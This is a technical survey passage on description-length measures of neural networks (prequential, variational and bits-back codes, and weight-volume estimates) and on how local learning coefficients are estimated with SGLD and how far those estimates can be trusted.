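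| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,930,000 | 1.06 | 570,000 | 41,000 |

The MNIST figure is imprecise because a test loss anywhere between 0.015 and 0.025 rounds to 0.02. This puts the last entry between about 55 and 110. Harder tasks require more bits, as expected, but a single total isn't enough to show that the regret grows as λ ln n.

Another of their experiments shows that total code length can be a misleading guide to λ. They overlaid three MNIST digits as the red, green and blue channels of one image and let the red digit determine the label. After training, held-out performance did not clearly favor either a network that received only the red channel or networks that also received the distracting ones. The prequential code was about 300 nats shorter for the red-only network. Nearly all of that difference arose in the first 2,000 of 100,000 examples, after which the curves of cumulative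 code length ran almost parallel. A difference of 26 in λ would also produce a gap of 300 nats at 100,000 examples, but about 100 of those nats would have accumulated after the first 2,000. The distracting channels therefore seem to have added much more to the code length of the early examples than to its later rate of growth.

### Does regret bound the length of the weights?

The prequential code encodes labels, but Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that its regret also bounds the length of a description of the trained network. Suppose we repeatedly draw labels for a fixed set of images from their true distribution and train a network on each draw. The trained weights then have a probability distribution, and a code based on that distribution could transmit them. If training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the expected length of the weights under this code. If training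 is random, the expected regret is at least the mutual information between labels and weights, which is the length left after subtracting the random training bits that the receiver can recover.

The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels a probability at least as high as their probability given the images, the trained weights and the process that generates labels. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, and to fail when it underfits or when the weights nearly determine the labels. They can't check it directly, because the distribution of trained weights has no formula.

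The theorem's lower bound on the regret may be very low, because the mutual information between labels and weights can't exceed the uncertainty in the labels given the images. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 leave little doubt about the label, so the mutual information is small there no matter how complicated the network is. If the images determined the labels, it would be zero, and the assumption would hold only for a network with a training loss of exactly zero. We can therefore learn little from the bound about how many bits the weights need on a clean dataset.

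Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, varying depth (up to 40 blocks), batch size, weight decay and seed. They compared the regret per image with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on test and training data. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation was 0.92 for both the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these gaps. They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100 and again report correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks were badly underfitted and had negative regret, which can't bound a description length.

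Part of this correlation is built in, because regret per image and the gap in loss both subtract the final training loss. Regret per image subtracts it from the average loss on unseen images during training, and the gap in loss subtracts it from the final loss on unseen images. The two would correlate strongly even if regret had no relation to the length of the weights. The gap in error rate doesn't include the training loss, but it also compares performance on seen and unseen images. The results are good evidence that regret predicts generalization among similar networks, but weak evidence that it measures the length of the weights.

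### Training loss or test loss as the baseline

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss. They call the result excess description length and use it to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. For the ideal Bayesian predictor, the loss on new items after n items is λ/n above the minimum, so this baseline lowers the total by only λ nats and leaves the slope unchanged.

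The baseline matters a great deal for a network that memorizes. If random labels replace the 60,000 MNIST labels, a counting argument from Blier and Ollivier gives a 99.9% chance that no code can save more than 11 of the 199,000 bits. A large network can still fit all the random labels, so its final training loss is close to zero and its regret is close to 199,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues show that the excess description length is zero on average if the network keeps predicting all classes with equal probability, because it has learned nothing that transfers to new items. The LLC of a memorizing network, measured on its training data, reflects how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce the random labels, so regret against the training loss is a closer counterpart to it than excess description length.

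The information in the labels limits what both versions can measure. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner choosing among m possible rules, only one of which is consistent with the first example. That example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, but with K classes its label adds at most log₂ K bits to the code. The receiver already has the images, so the total doesn't include what the network learns from them.

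### Predicting which solution a network will learn

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use prequential length to measure how complex each feature is for a network to learn. The network classifies images of handwritten digits by whether the digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color and a small watermark also predict the label, but both relationships vary with the source of the image. To measure one feature, they shuffle all the others so that only that feature carries information, train a network on the shuffled data, and compute the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

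The total description length when using a feature is this complexity term plus N times the loss per label, where N is the number of training images. As N grows, the feature with the shortest total switches from a simple, inaccurate one to a complex, accurate one, as in the earlier comparison of separate minima. Marty and colleagues then trained networks on the original mixture at many values of N. To detect the switch, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded which shuffling reduced accuracy most. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the switch occurred had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory implies, and the evidence comes from a single artificial task with separable features.

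In Urdshals and colleagues' formula for that comparison, nL(w_j) + λ_j log n, the complexity term grows with the amount of data, whereas Marty and colleagues assign each fully trained network a fixed complexity. Marty and colleagues partly allow for growth by treating partially trained versions of each network as separate candidates. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that networks trade complexity against loss, but it doesn't test whether the complexity term grows as λ log n.

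### Structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the split between bits for the model and bits for the data is a heuristic. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. They estimate it in two ways, from the area above the final loss and by requential coding, and regard only the second as rigorous. In requential coding, a trained teacher network generates synthetic data and a student network learns from it. The total length is the sum over training steps of the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. The message describes only the student, so it includes no real labels whose noise would have to be subtracted.

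Finzi and colleagues compared the prequential and heuristic estimates on four groups of datasets. The prequential estimate was typically larger, but the two correlated well, particularly within each group. The heuristic seems good enough for ranking datasets, but its absolute values, and any λ derived from them, are less reliable.

They also remark that the amount of structure in some natural data grows as a power of the dataset size, which is much faster than a logarithm. If the excess loss fell as 1/√i instead of 1/i, for example, the regret would grow as √n, and each doubling of the data would add more bits than the one before. The plot of regret against log n would curve upward, and dividing the regret by ln n would give a larger λ for a larger sample. A fixed slope requires that the network can express the true distribution and that n is large enough for the λ log n term to dominate,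 and neither is certain for natural images or text.

### A training procedure and a point in weight space

Regret accumulates over a whole training run, so it depends on the initial weights, learning rate, data order and block sizes as well as on the final network. Donoway and colleagues state this dependence on the training algorithm as a formal proposition and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. Blier and Ollivier found a large effect of this kind on CIFAR-10. Their best code for the labels took 45.3 kilobits, compared with 166 for a uniform code, and used a deep convolutional network trained with data augmentation and batch normalization. The same architecture needed a longer code without these two techniques.

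Their network also had to make up for poor predictions early in the sequence. After 1,000 images it predicted new labels better than guessing, but the accumulated length fell below that of the uniform code only after 5,000. When the sender could switch to whichever of four models predicted each block best, the total fell to 34.6 kilobits. Switching saved bits on blocks during the sequence and left the final network unchanged.

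The LLC, by contrast, is a property of one point in weight space, given a loss function. If we start a run at weights that already minimize the loss, the network's regret is close to zero, but its LLC is the same as if we had trained it from scratch to that point. A pretrained network that needs only slight fine-tuning is close to this case. The LLC at the end of a run also doesn't measure how many examples the network needed to get there.

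Even for the ideal Bayesian predictor, the slope of regret against log n is the global learning coefficient, not the LLC at the point where gradient training stops. Regret and the LLC should therefore agree only when the networks share an architecture and training procedure, start from random weights, learn similarly early on, and are trained on enough data for the slope to settle.

None of the experiments described here included LLC estimates for the networks whose prequential lengths were measured, so they don't show whether the two measures rank networks in the same order. A simple test would be to train a network from scratch at each of several dataset sizes t, multiply its excess loss on new data by t, and compare the result with the LLC estimated at its weights. Under the λ/i law, the product is λ at every t.

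The main difficulty with real data is that the lowest achievable loss is unknown, so we can't compute the excess loss exactly. Requential coding would solve this problem if its teacher and student had the same architecture. The student could then express the teacher's distribution, as the theorem requires, and the excess loss would be the KL divergence between two known networks.

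## Variational and bits-back codes for the weights

The receiver of a prequential code rebuilds the network by training on the labels. A sender can instead transmit the weights, but rounding them all to the same precision wastes bits on weights that hardly matter. The bits-back argument avoids this waste. The sender uses random bits to choose which weights to transmit, and the receiver recovers those bits. Wallace introduced the idea in 1990, and *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied it to neural networks.

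### The protocol

As in the prequential code, the receiver lacks only the labels. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution p over the weights and a deterministic training procedure that produces a distribution q over the weights instead of a single setting, for example a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight. (In this section, q is not the true distribution of the data.) The sender also has a second message to deliver whose bits look random, such as a compressed file.

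1. The sender trains on the labels and obtains q.
2. The sender uses bits of the second message to draw finely rounded weights w from q. This uses up −log₂ q(w) bits of the message.
3. The sender encodes w under the prior, which takes −log₂ p(w) bits.
4. The sender encodes the labels with the network at w.
5. The receiver decodes w and then the labels, and runs the same training procedure to obtain q. From q and w, the receiver works out which bits of the second message led to w.

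The bits recovered in the last step were delivered free, so we subtract them from the cost. On average, the net length is

KL(q‖p) + E_q[ loss summed over the data ],

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. This is the length of the variational code. The fineness of the rounding doesn't affect it, because each extra digit adds as much to the bits recovered as to the bits sent.

For example, suppose the prior for one weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the weight is rounded to a multiple of 2⁻²⁰, sending it takes 21.5 bits on average, of which the receiver recovers 18.7, so the net description length is 2.8 bits. Doubling the standard deviation of q saves about one more bit but usually raises the loss. Hinton and van Camp added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted its level during learning to best trade off squared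 error against information in the weights.

Valpola (2000) points out that ordinary rounding, which sends each weight to finite accuracy, is a special case of bits-back coding in which q is uniform over the rounding interval.

### The free energy

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution p(w)p(D|w)/Z, where D is the data and Z is the Bayesian evidence. Substituting this into the variational code length gives, for any q,

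length = −log Z + KL(q‖posterior).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the shortest code uses the exact posterior, and its length is −log Z. This quantity is called the free energy. It is also the code length of the ideal Bayesian predictor, so the best bits-back code and the ideal prequential code have the same length, although only one of them transmits weights. Under the assumptions discussed earlier, the free energy in nats is

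nL_n(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + O(1).

The KL(q‖p) term accounts for nearly all of the λ ln n. The noise in the weights raises the total loss on the data by only a bounded amount, which averages λ nats for a quadratic loss.

With a prior spread over the whole weight space, λ is the global learning coefficient. If we confine the prior to a small ball around a local minimum w*, λ is the LLC of w*.

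### Two weights that must match

The exact posterior of a large network is too complicated to write down, so practical variational codes choose q from a simple family, usually one in which every weight varies independently. The following example, which is original arithmetic and not a published result, shows how many bits this can waste.

Let the excess loss be (w₁ − w₂)² and the prior uniform over the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero along the whole diagonal and rises quadratically away from it, so the LLC is λ = ½. For large n, the excess loss contributes a factor of about ½√(π/n) to the evidence, so coding with the exact posterior takes about ½ ln n + 0.12 nats.

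If w₁ and w₂ are independent Gaussians with the same mean and variance s², the expected total excess loss over n items is 2ns² and KL(q‖p) is ln 4 − ln(2πe s²). Their sum is smallest at s² = 1/(2n), where it is ln n + 0.24 nats. For a million items, that is 20.3 bits, compared with 10.1 for the exact posterior.

The exact posterior determines the difference between the weights and leaves their shared value free. Independent distributions over w₁ and w₂ can keep the difference small only by determining both weights. Independent distributions over w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + w₂ would again need only ½ ln n. This change of coordinates shortens the practical code but leaves the LLC unchanged.

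The next table compares the leading coefficients for several losses.

| Excess loss | λ | Coefficient of ln n with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² | ½ | ½ |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | ¾ | ¾ |
| (w₁ − w₂)² | ½ | 1 |

The first three rows match because their flat directions line up with single weights. For w₁², the sender leaves w₂ at its prior, which adds nothing to the code length. The variational code can also rank solutions in the wrong order. In the last two rows, (w₁ − w₂)² has a lower λ than w₁² + w₂⁴ but a longer code.

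For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, the best Gaussian with independent weights gives weight i a variance of 1/(nHᵢᵢ), where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature when only that weight moves. Every weight with nonzero curvature adds ½ ln n to the code length, while λ is half the number of curved directions. In the earlier example of 1,000 weights with 100 curved directions, λ is 50, but if those directions mix all the weights, the variational code's coefficient of ln n is 500, as for a regular model. Real networks contain degeneracies of this kind. For example, if a linear network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a target of 6, the loss is flat along the curve ab = 6, which is not parallel to either axis at (2, 3).

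### Variational lengths of real networks

Blier and Ollivier were surprised by how long the variational code was, since it is designed to be short. Their best variational code for the MNIST labels took 22.2 kilobits in one table and 24.1 in another, with test accuracies of 98.2% and 95.5%. The prequential code took 4.1 kilobits and reached 99.5%. On CIFAR-10 the variational code took 89.0 kilobits, about twice as many as the prequential code, and its accuracy was 66.5% or 61.6%, depending on the table, compared with 93.3%. Part of the accuracy gap on MNIST arose because they tested with weights drawn from q instead of the average weights.

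The models with the shortest variational codes were smaller than the networks people usually train. Blier and Ollivier suggest that compression may be poor because the optimizer does not find the best q, because no distribution in the family of independent Gaussians is close to the posterior, or because the exact Bayesian code is itself longer than the prequential one. They think the prior is unlikely to be the cause, because changing its variance and form gave similar results. The example of two matching weights shows how restricting q to independent weights could cause a large gap, but they did not measure how much of the gap this restriction explains.

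The variational code is never shorter than the free energy, so its length gives an upper bound on λ ln n, apart from the loss of the best weights and smaller terms. On MNIST, treating all 22.2 kilobits as λ log₂ n gives a λ of 1,400, while the same calculation for the prequential code gave 258. The architectures differ, so the two bounds apply to different values of λ, but the variational bound is evidently loose. Measuring the code length at several dataset sizes and taking its slope against ln n would remove the constant terms, but the slope would still exceed λ wherever independent distributions over the weights cannot follow the flat directions.

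Variational training also finds its own weights, so its code length doesn't describe a network that is already trained. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST images with random labels. Variational training did not memorize the labels. It ended with a code as long as the uniform code and no information in the weights. With the true labels, about half of the code length was information in the weights. To describe a given network, we would have to fix the mean of q at its weights and adjust only the noise.

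Researchers still use the variational code as a complexity score for small networks. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, fit networks to predict one variable from another in both directions and take the direction with the shorter total code as the causal one. They report better results than related methods on most of their benchmarks. Only the difference between the two code lengths matters here, so the codes can be somewhat loose if the looseness is about equal in both directions.

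### Sending a network without its data

Bits-back coding requires the receiver to reconstruct q by repeating the training, which requires the data. A phone that receives only a network's weights therefore cannot recover any bits. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, note that bits-back is often impractical, and instead send each weight with a limited number of bits. They also learn the prior during retraining, as a mixture of Gaussians, which pulls the weights into a few clusters. This compressed a small MNIST network 64-fold, while its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 98.06%.

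Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, use the noise in q to decide how much precision to keep. Their prior favors values near zero for all of a neuron's weights at once, so training removes whole neurons. For each remaining weight matrix, they compute the average variance under q and drop the digits that this noise makes meaningless. Some layers needed only 5 bits per weight. They warn that independent distributions can underestimate the variance, in which case the method would keep more digits than necessary. The same happens in the example of two matching weights, where the independent Gaussians are much narrower than the range over which both weights can move together.

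This method produces a single rounded setting of the weights, so it doesn't achieve the bits-back cost. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) comes close to that cost without sending the data. The sender and receiver share a random number generator that produces a numbered list of candidate weights from p. The sender picks one of the first K = e^KL(q‖p) candidates with probability proportional to q(w)/p(w) and transmits its number, which takes log₂ K bits, equal to KL(q‖p) in bits. The receiver runs the generator to the same position and obtains the weights.

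The number of candidates grows exponentially with the code length, so Havasi and colleagues split the weights into blocks. For their MNIST network they allowed 20 bits per block, or about a million candidates. After fixing one block, they continued training the others to compensate for a poor choice. They also forced some weights to share values.

The following table gives results that Havasi and colleagues list for two standard networks. The last column is calculated from their compression ratios, assuming 32 bits per original weight.

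| Network and method | Size | Test error | Bits per original weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% | 32 |
| Bayesian compression | 2.3 kB | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| Minimal random code, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% | 0.06 |
| Minimal random code, smallest | 1.52 kB | 0.96% | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% | 32 |
| Bayesian compression | 525 kB | 9.2% | 0.28 |
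| Minimal random code, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% | 0.20 |
| Minimal random code, smallest | 135 kB | 10.0% | 0.07 |

All the compressed networks take far less than one bit per original weight. However, these methods retrain the weights to make them easier to compress, so the sizes measure how compressible a network can become. They could be small even if the LLC of the original network were large.

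Later research uses the name relative entropy coding for the general problem of sending a random sample from q in about KL(q‖p) bits, using shared randomness. Flamich's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2024, online 2025), proves limits on both code length and computing time. Most of the simplest algorithms would need thousands of years to encode a thumbnail-sized image, and Flamich shows that they cannot be improved in general. He develops algorithms with the best possible running time for some restricted choices of q and p. To compress images, audio, video and protein structures, he trains a small network to reproduce a single item and then encodes that network's weights. The approach competes with quantization in these applications, but each network's weights encode one item rather than a general ability.

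### Measuring the volume around a network

A bits-back code can also take q to be the prior p restricted to a region A of acceptable weights. Then q(w)/p(w) equals 1/P(A) everywhere in A, where P(A) is the prior probability of the region, so the net code length for the weights is −log₂ P(A) bits. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate such probabilities in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, using the initialization distribution as the prior.

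They define the region by behavior instead of loss, as the set of weights whose predictions stay within a chosen average KL divergence, usually 0.01 nats, of the trained network's predictions. The straight line from the trained weights to each point must also stay inside the region. To estimate its volume, they pick random directions and find the distance along each one at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the d-th power of this distance.

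The average depends almost entirely on rare long directions, which a sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will miss. The method is therefore very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, but it can underestimate it by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often along weights that seem to matter little, according to the averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps during training.

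For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at one in 10^360,000,000. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits normally used to store one. The underestimated volume probably accounts for some of the excess. The prior may account for more, because it gives very little probability to weights that training has moved far from their typical initial size.

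The estimates are more useful for comparisons. The volume shrank as Pythia 31M trained, so its description length grew. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 and pushed one of them to perform badly on a held-out set of images. This "poisoned" network had the larger volume for much of training but ended with the smaller volume, and hence the longer description. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

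Scherlis and Belrose found that log volume rose with log cutoff at a slope consistent with d/2, the LLC of a regular model. They suggest this is because divergence from the trained network may be less degenerate than the training loss, and because the Gaussian prior limits how much the flat directions contribute. But their sampling method would tend to produce this slope even for a degenerate network.

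The earlier example has a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights, 100 directions of curvature 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. With a standard Gaussian prior centered on the trained weights, specifying the acceptable region takes about 550 bits, and the true slope is λ = 50. A random direction has about a tenth of its squared length in the curved directions, so the loss along it reaches the tolerance at a distance of about 0.45. Specifying a ball of that radius in all 1,000 dimensions takes about 5,400 bits. The ball's radius is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so its slope is 500, or d/2.

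Sampling preferentially along the flat directions would correct this, but the adjustment based on Adam treats each weight separately and cannot follow directions that mix many weights. On a network with 4,810 weights, Scherlis and Belrose also tried the full Hessian of the divergence, which can represent such directions. To their surprise, it gave nearly the same estimate as no adjustment. They suggest computing the volume from a series of SGLD runs (gradient steps with added noise), which is much slower but could serve as a check on their method.

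## How the LLC is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

The standard method of estimating the LLC, which Lau and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, uses the gradient instead of trying random directions. It perturbs the trained weights with noise, uses the gradient to push them back wherever the loss rises, and measures the average rise in the loss.

### From volume to an average loss

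Suppose we draw weights near w* with probability proportional to e^(−nβK(w)), where K(w) is the excess loss, n is the number of data points, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws concentrate at low loss. By the volume law with m = 1, the volume of weights whose excess loss is close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The excess losses of the draws then follow a gamma distribution, with density proportional to K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK) and mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

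The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ),

where L_n is the average loss on the n data points. E is the average over weights drawn from the localized, tempered posterior, which has a density proportional to

exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

A β below 1 "tempers" the posterior by weakening the influence of the data. The second term pulls the draws toward w* with strength γ and replaces the ball in the definition of the LLC.

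### The settings and the sampling loop

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n, a value from Watanabe's work on estimating the free energy. At this temperature, the average of nL_n matches the free energy in its leading terms, apart from a random error of order √(λ ln n / 2). Dividing by ln n gives an error in λ of about 7 when λ is 1,000 and n is 60,000, which is small compared with the other problems described below.

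The localization strength γ limits how far the draws spread. A weight that doesn't affect the loss ends up with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 1 for γ = 1 and 0.06 for γ = 300. If γ is too large, it overwhelms the gradient and the draws no longer reflect the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues advise values from 1 to 10 when sampling goes wrong, although they used 100 for two of their own networks.

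They regard the step size η as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain of samples doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. They recommend tuning η until an exact sampling algorithm (MALA, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm) would accept each step with an average probability of 0.9 to 0.95. Their appendix advises raising η when acceptance is too low, which must be a slip, because larger steps cause larger errors.

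The chain has to run until the loss stops rising. The loop is:

1. Start at w = w* and compute L_n(w*) on the whole dataset.
2. Draw a small batch of data and record its loss at w.
3. Compute the gradient g of that loss and replace w by w − (η/2)(nβg + γ(w − w*)) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen chain length. Discard the early part of the chain, average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ.

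Lau and colleagues often discard the first 90% of the sampling chain. On a small ReLU network, their minibatch sampler gave estimates that agreed with those from MALA on the full dataset, while using much less computation. This agreement shows that small batches do little harm, but not that either estimate equals the true LLC.

The preconditioned variant multiplies the gradient and the pull toward w* by a separate factor a for each weight, so that weights with very different curvatures can move at suitable speeds. It must also multiply the variance of the noise by a to leave the target distribution unchanged. The update printed by Lau and colleagues omits this factor, and a chain run as printed would settle at 1/a times the intended variance. They tested preconditioning by rescaling two adjacent ReLU layers in opposite directions, over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant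 within statistical error, as it should, because this rescaling does not change the LLC. However, they set the factors by hand from the known rescaling, and in practice an algorithm would have to learn them.

### What the estimator returns for a quadratic loss

The estimator's behavior is easy to work out for one direction in which the excess loss is ½hu², where u is the displacement and h the curvature. The draws of u are Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average excess loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). The direction therefore adds

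½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, and the total is the sum over all directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the same formula and credit David MacKay's 1992 work on counting well-determined parameters. The numerical examples below are again original arithmetic unless credited to someone.

A direction with curvature h far above γ/(nβ) adds ½ to the estimate, just as it adds ½ to λ. A direction with curvature far below this threshold adds only nβh/(2γ). With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the threshold is 10, and directions far below it add h/20. If nearly all directions are far below the threshold, the estimate is about Tr(H)/20, so it measures the total curvature of the loss rather than the number of constrained directions.

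Low values of nβ occur in practice. For a small language model, Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln 100 and γ = 100. If n is 100, their training batch size, then nβ is 21.7 and the threshold curvature is 4.6.

LLC estimates can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose network A has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 and network B has 100 directions of curvature 10, with all other directions flat. The true LLCs are 500 for A and 50 for B, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 300 the estimates are 5 for A and 25 for B.

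This matters for the comparison with compression because the critical quantization level for a quadratic loss is proportional to √Tr(H). If the estimated LLC is proportional to Tr(H), the two will rise and fall together even among networks with identical true LLCs.

The formula also assumes that the chain has reached equilibrium. After T steps from w*, the variance in a direction is only a fraction 1 − exp(−ηT(nβh + γ)) of its final value. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and mostly 3,000 steps for the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000, nβ is 4,621. The table shows how much one direction adds to the estimate under these settings, ignoring the noise from small batches.

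| Curvature h | nβ = 30, γ = 300, equilibrium | nβ = 4,621, γ = 1, equilibrium | nβ = 4,621, γ = 1, after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the ResNet18 settings, almost every direction in the table would contribute fully at equilibrium, but after 3,000 steps, directions with curvature below about 0.25 contribute less than half of their full share. The localization has almost no effect in these runs, since a pull of strength γ = 1 takes about ten million steps to act, so step size and chain length together determine which directions count. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift in the recorded loss can mean a serious underestimate, and low-curvature directions would produce such a drift.

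A correctly preconditioned chain has the same equilibrium as one without preconditioning but reaches it sooner in some directions, so an estimate from a short chain will differ. The formula also changes if the pull toward w* is measured in rescaled units. When one unit of displacement corresponds to a change of s in the weight, s²h replaces h. Ji and colleagues use such units and set s to the typical size of the weights in each matrix.

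### Calibration against exact values

The most thorough check of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear step. Aoyagi published a formula for their global learning coefficient, λ, in 2024. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight weights, so d/2 is 4. For this network, the formula gives λ = 2 when the target is an invertible matrix and λ = 3/2 when the target is zero.

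Lau and colleagues generated random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. They reduced the rank of many of the matrices to make the networks more degenerate, and reported 545 runs. The estimates agreed closely with the exact coefficients at all sizes. They were also accurate at weights found by training, even though training and estimation used the same data.

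These results show that the method can work at large scale, but they come from favorable conditions. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, so directions that change the network's function probably have high curvature, while the remaining directions are exactly flat. For the largest networks, with 50,000 steps, a direction adds half of its full share to the estimate when its curvature is about 0.01. A transformer trained on text may have many directions with curvatures near or below that value, and the estimate then depends on the settings. Lau and colleagues also had to choose settings separately for each size class, with a step size 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest.

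Exact LLCs for other models would make it possible to test the sampler on less convenient shapes. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial loss in two weights. The algorithm plots each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are the exponents of w₁ and w₂. The Newton polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. In suitable coordinates, the LLC is λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal enters the polygon.

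For w₁²w₂⁴, the only point is (2, 4), the diagonal enters the polygon at (4, 4), and λ is ¼. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the diagonal enters at (4/3, 4/3), and λ is ¾. The result can depend on the choice of coordinates. For the loss (w₁ − w₂)², the polygon gives 1/δ = 1, but after replacing w₁ − w₂ with a single new coordinate, it gives the correct value of ½. Earlier methods for finding suitable coordinates did not always terminate. The new algorithm always does, and its running time is bounded. Applying it to small networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same two weights in every layer shows that λ can fall as layers are added.

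*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations such as swish. The bound on 2λ is the sum of two counts. The first is the number of weights attached to the hidden units that the target needs. The second is the largest number of items, counting fractions, that fit within the total number of input weights of the redundant hidden units, where each item uses as many weights as the order of one nonzero derivative of the activation.

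In a network with three swish units, one input, one output and a target of zero, all three units are redundant. The budget of 3 covers the items of size 1 and 2, so λ is at most 1, compared with d/2 = 3. With one input, the bound matches the known exact values, but with two or more it can exceed the true value. An estimate well above the bound would show that the sampling had gone wrong, but one below it could still be inaccurate.

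The true LLC isn't known for large transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues treat compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates at that scale. This is reasonable, but one can't use the correlation between compressibility and estimated LLC both to validate the estimates and to test the theory that lower-LLC networks compress better.

### Temperature and estimates in the hundreds

The sampled networks' loss exceeds the trained network's by λ̂/(nβ) on average, where λ̂ is the LLC estimate. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 300 means an average excess of 10 nats. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The sampled networks therefore behave very differently from the trained one, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit of zero excess loss.

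This may explain why estimates for networks with millions to billions of weights can be as low as a few hundred. An estimate of a million at nβ = 30 would require the loss to rise by an average of 33,000 nats. A confidently wrong network can have a higher loss than uniform guessing, but usually not by that much. Estimates at low nβ will therefore stay small no matter how many directions the data constrain.

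A higher nβ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a network with 1.86 million weights trained on MNIST, Lau and colleagues obtained estimates of about 1,000. At β = 1/ln n, nβ is 5,450, so the average rise in loss is 0.18 nats, which is still noticeable for a network that makes almost no errors on its training data.

The estimate will change with temperature if the loss has different shapes at different scales. For example, the excess loss u² + 100u⁴ has λ = ½ because the u² term dominates near zero. When nβ is far below 50, most draws lie where the 100u⁴ term dominates, and without localization the estimate approaches ¼.

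Ji and colleagues address this problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They report that under standard localization the draws move each weight by several times its size and change the model's predictions. When they made the localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the pull toward w*. They therefore perturb one attention head or feedforward block (MLP) at a time and keep the draws inside an explicit region where the predictions change little.

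They also compute the quadratic approximation on the same draws, which separates the effect of curvature from everything else. They say a sampler that leaves this region picks up mainly quartic terms in addition to curvature. Under weak localization, an estimate can therefore depend on features of the loss that have little to do with the trained solution.

### Missing convergence theory

Existing theory does not fully justify replacing the ball around w* with a Gaussian pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this leaves the coefficient unchanged under certain conditions on γ, but they leave specifying those conditions and proving the claim to future work. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that there is also no theoretical guarantee that the SGLD chain converges to its intended distribution.

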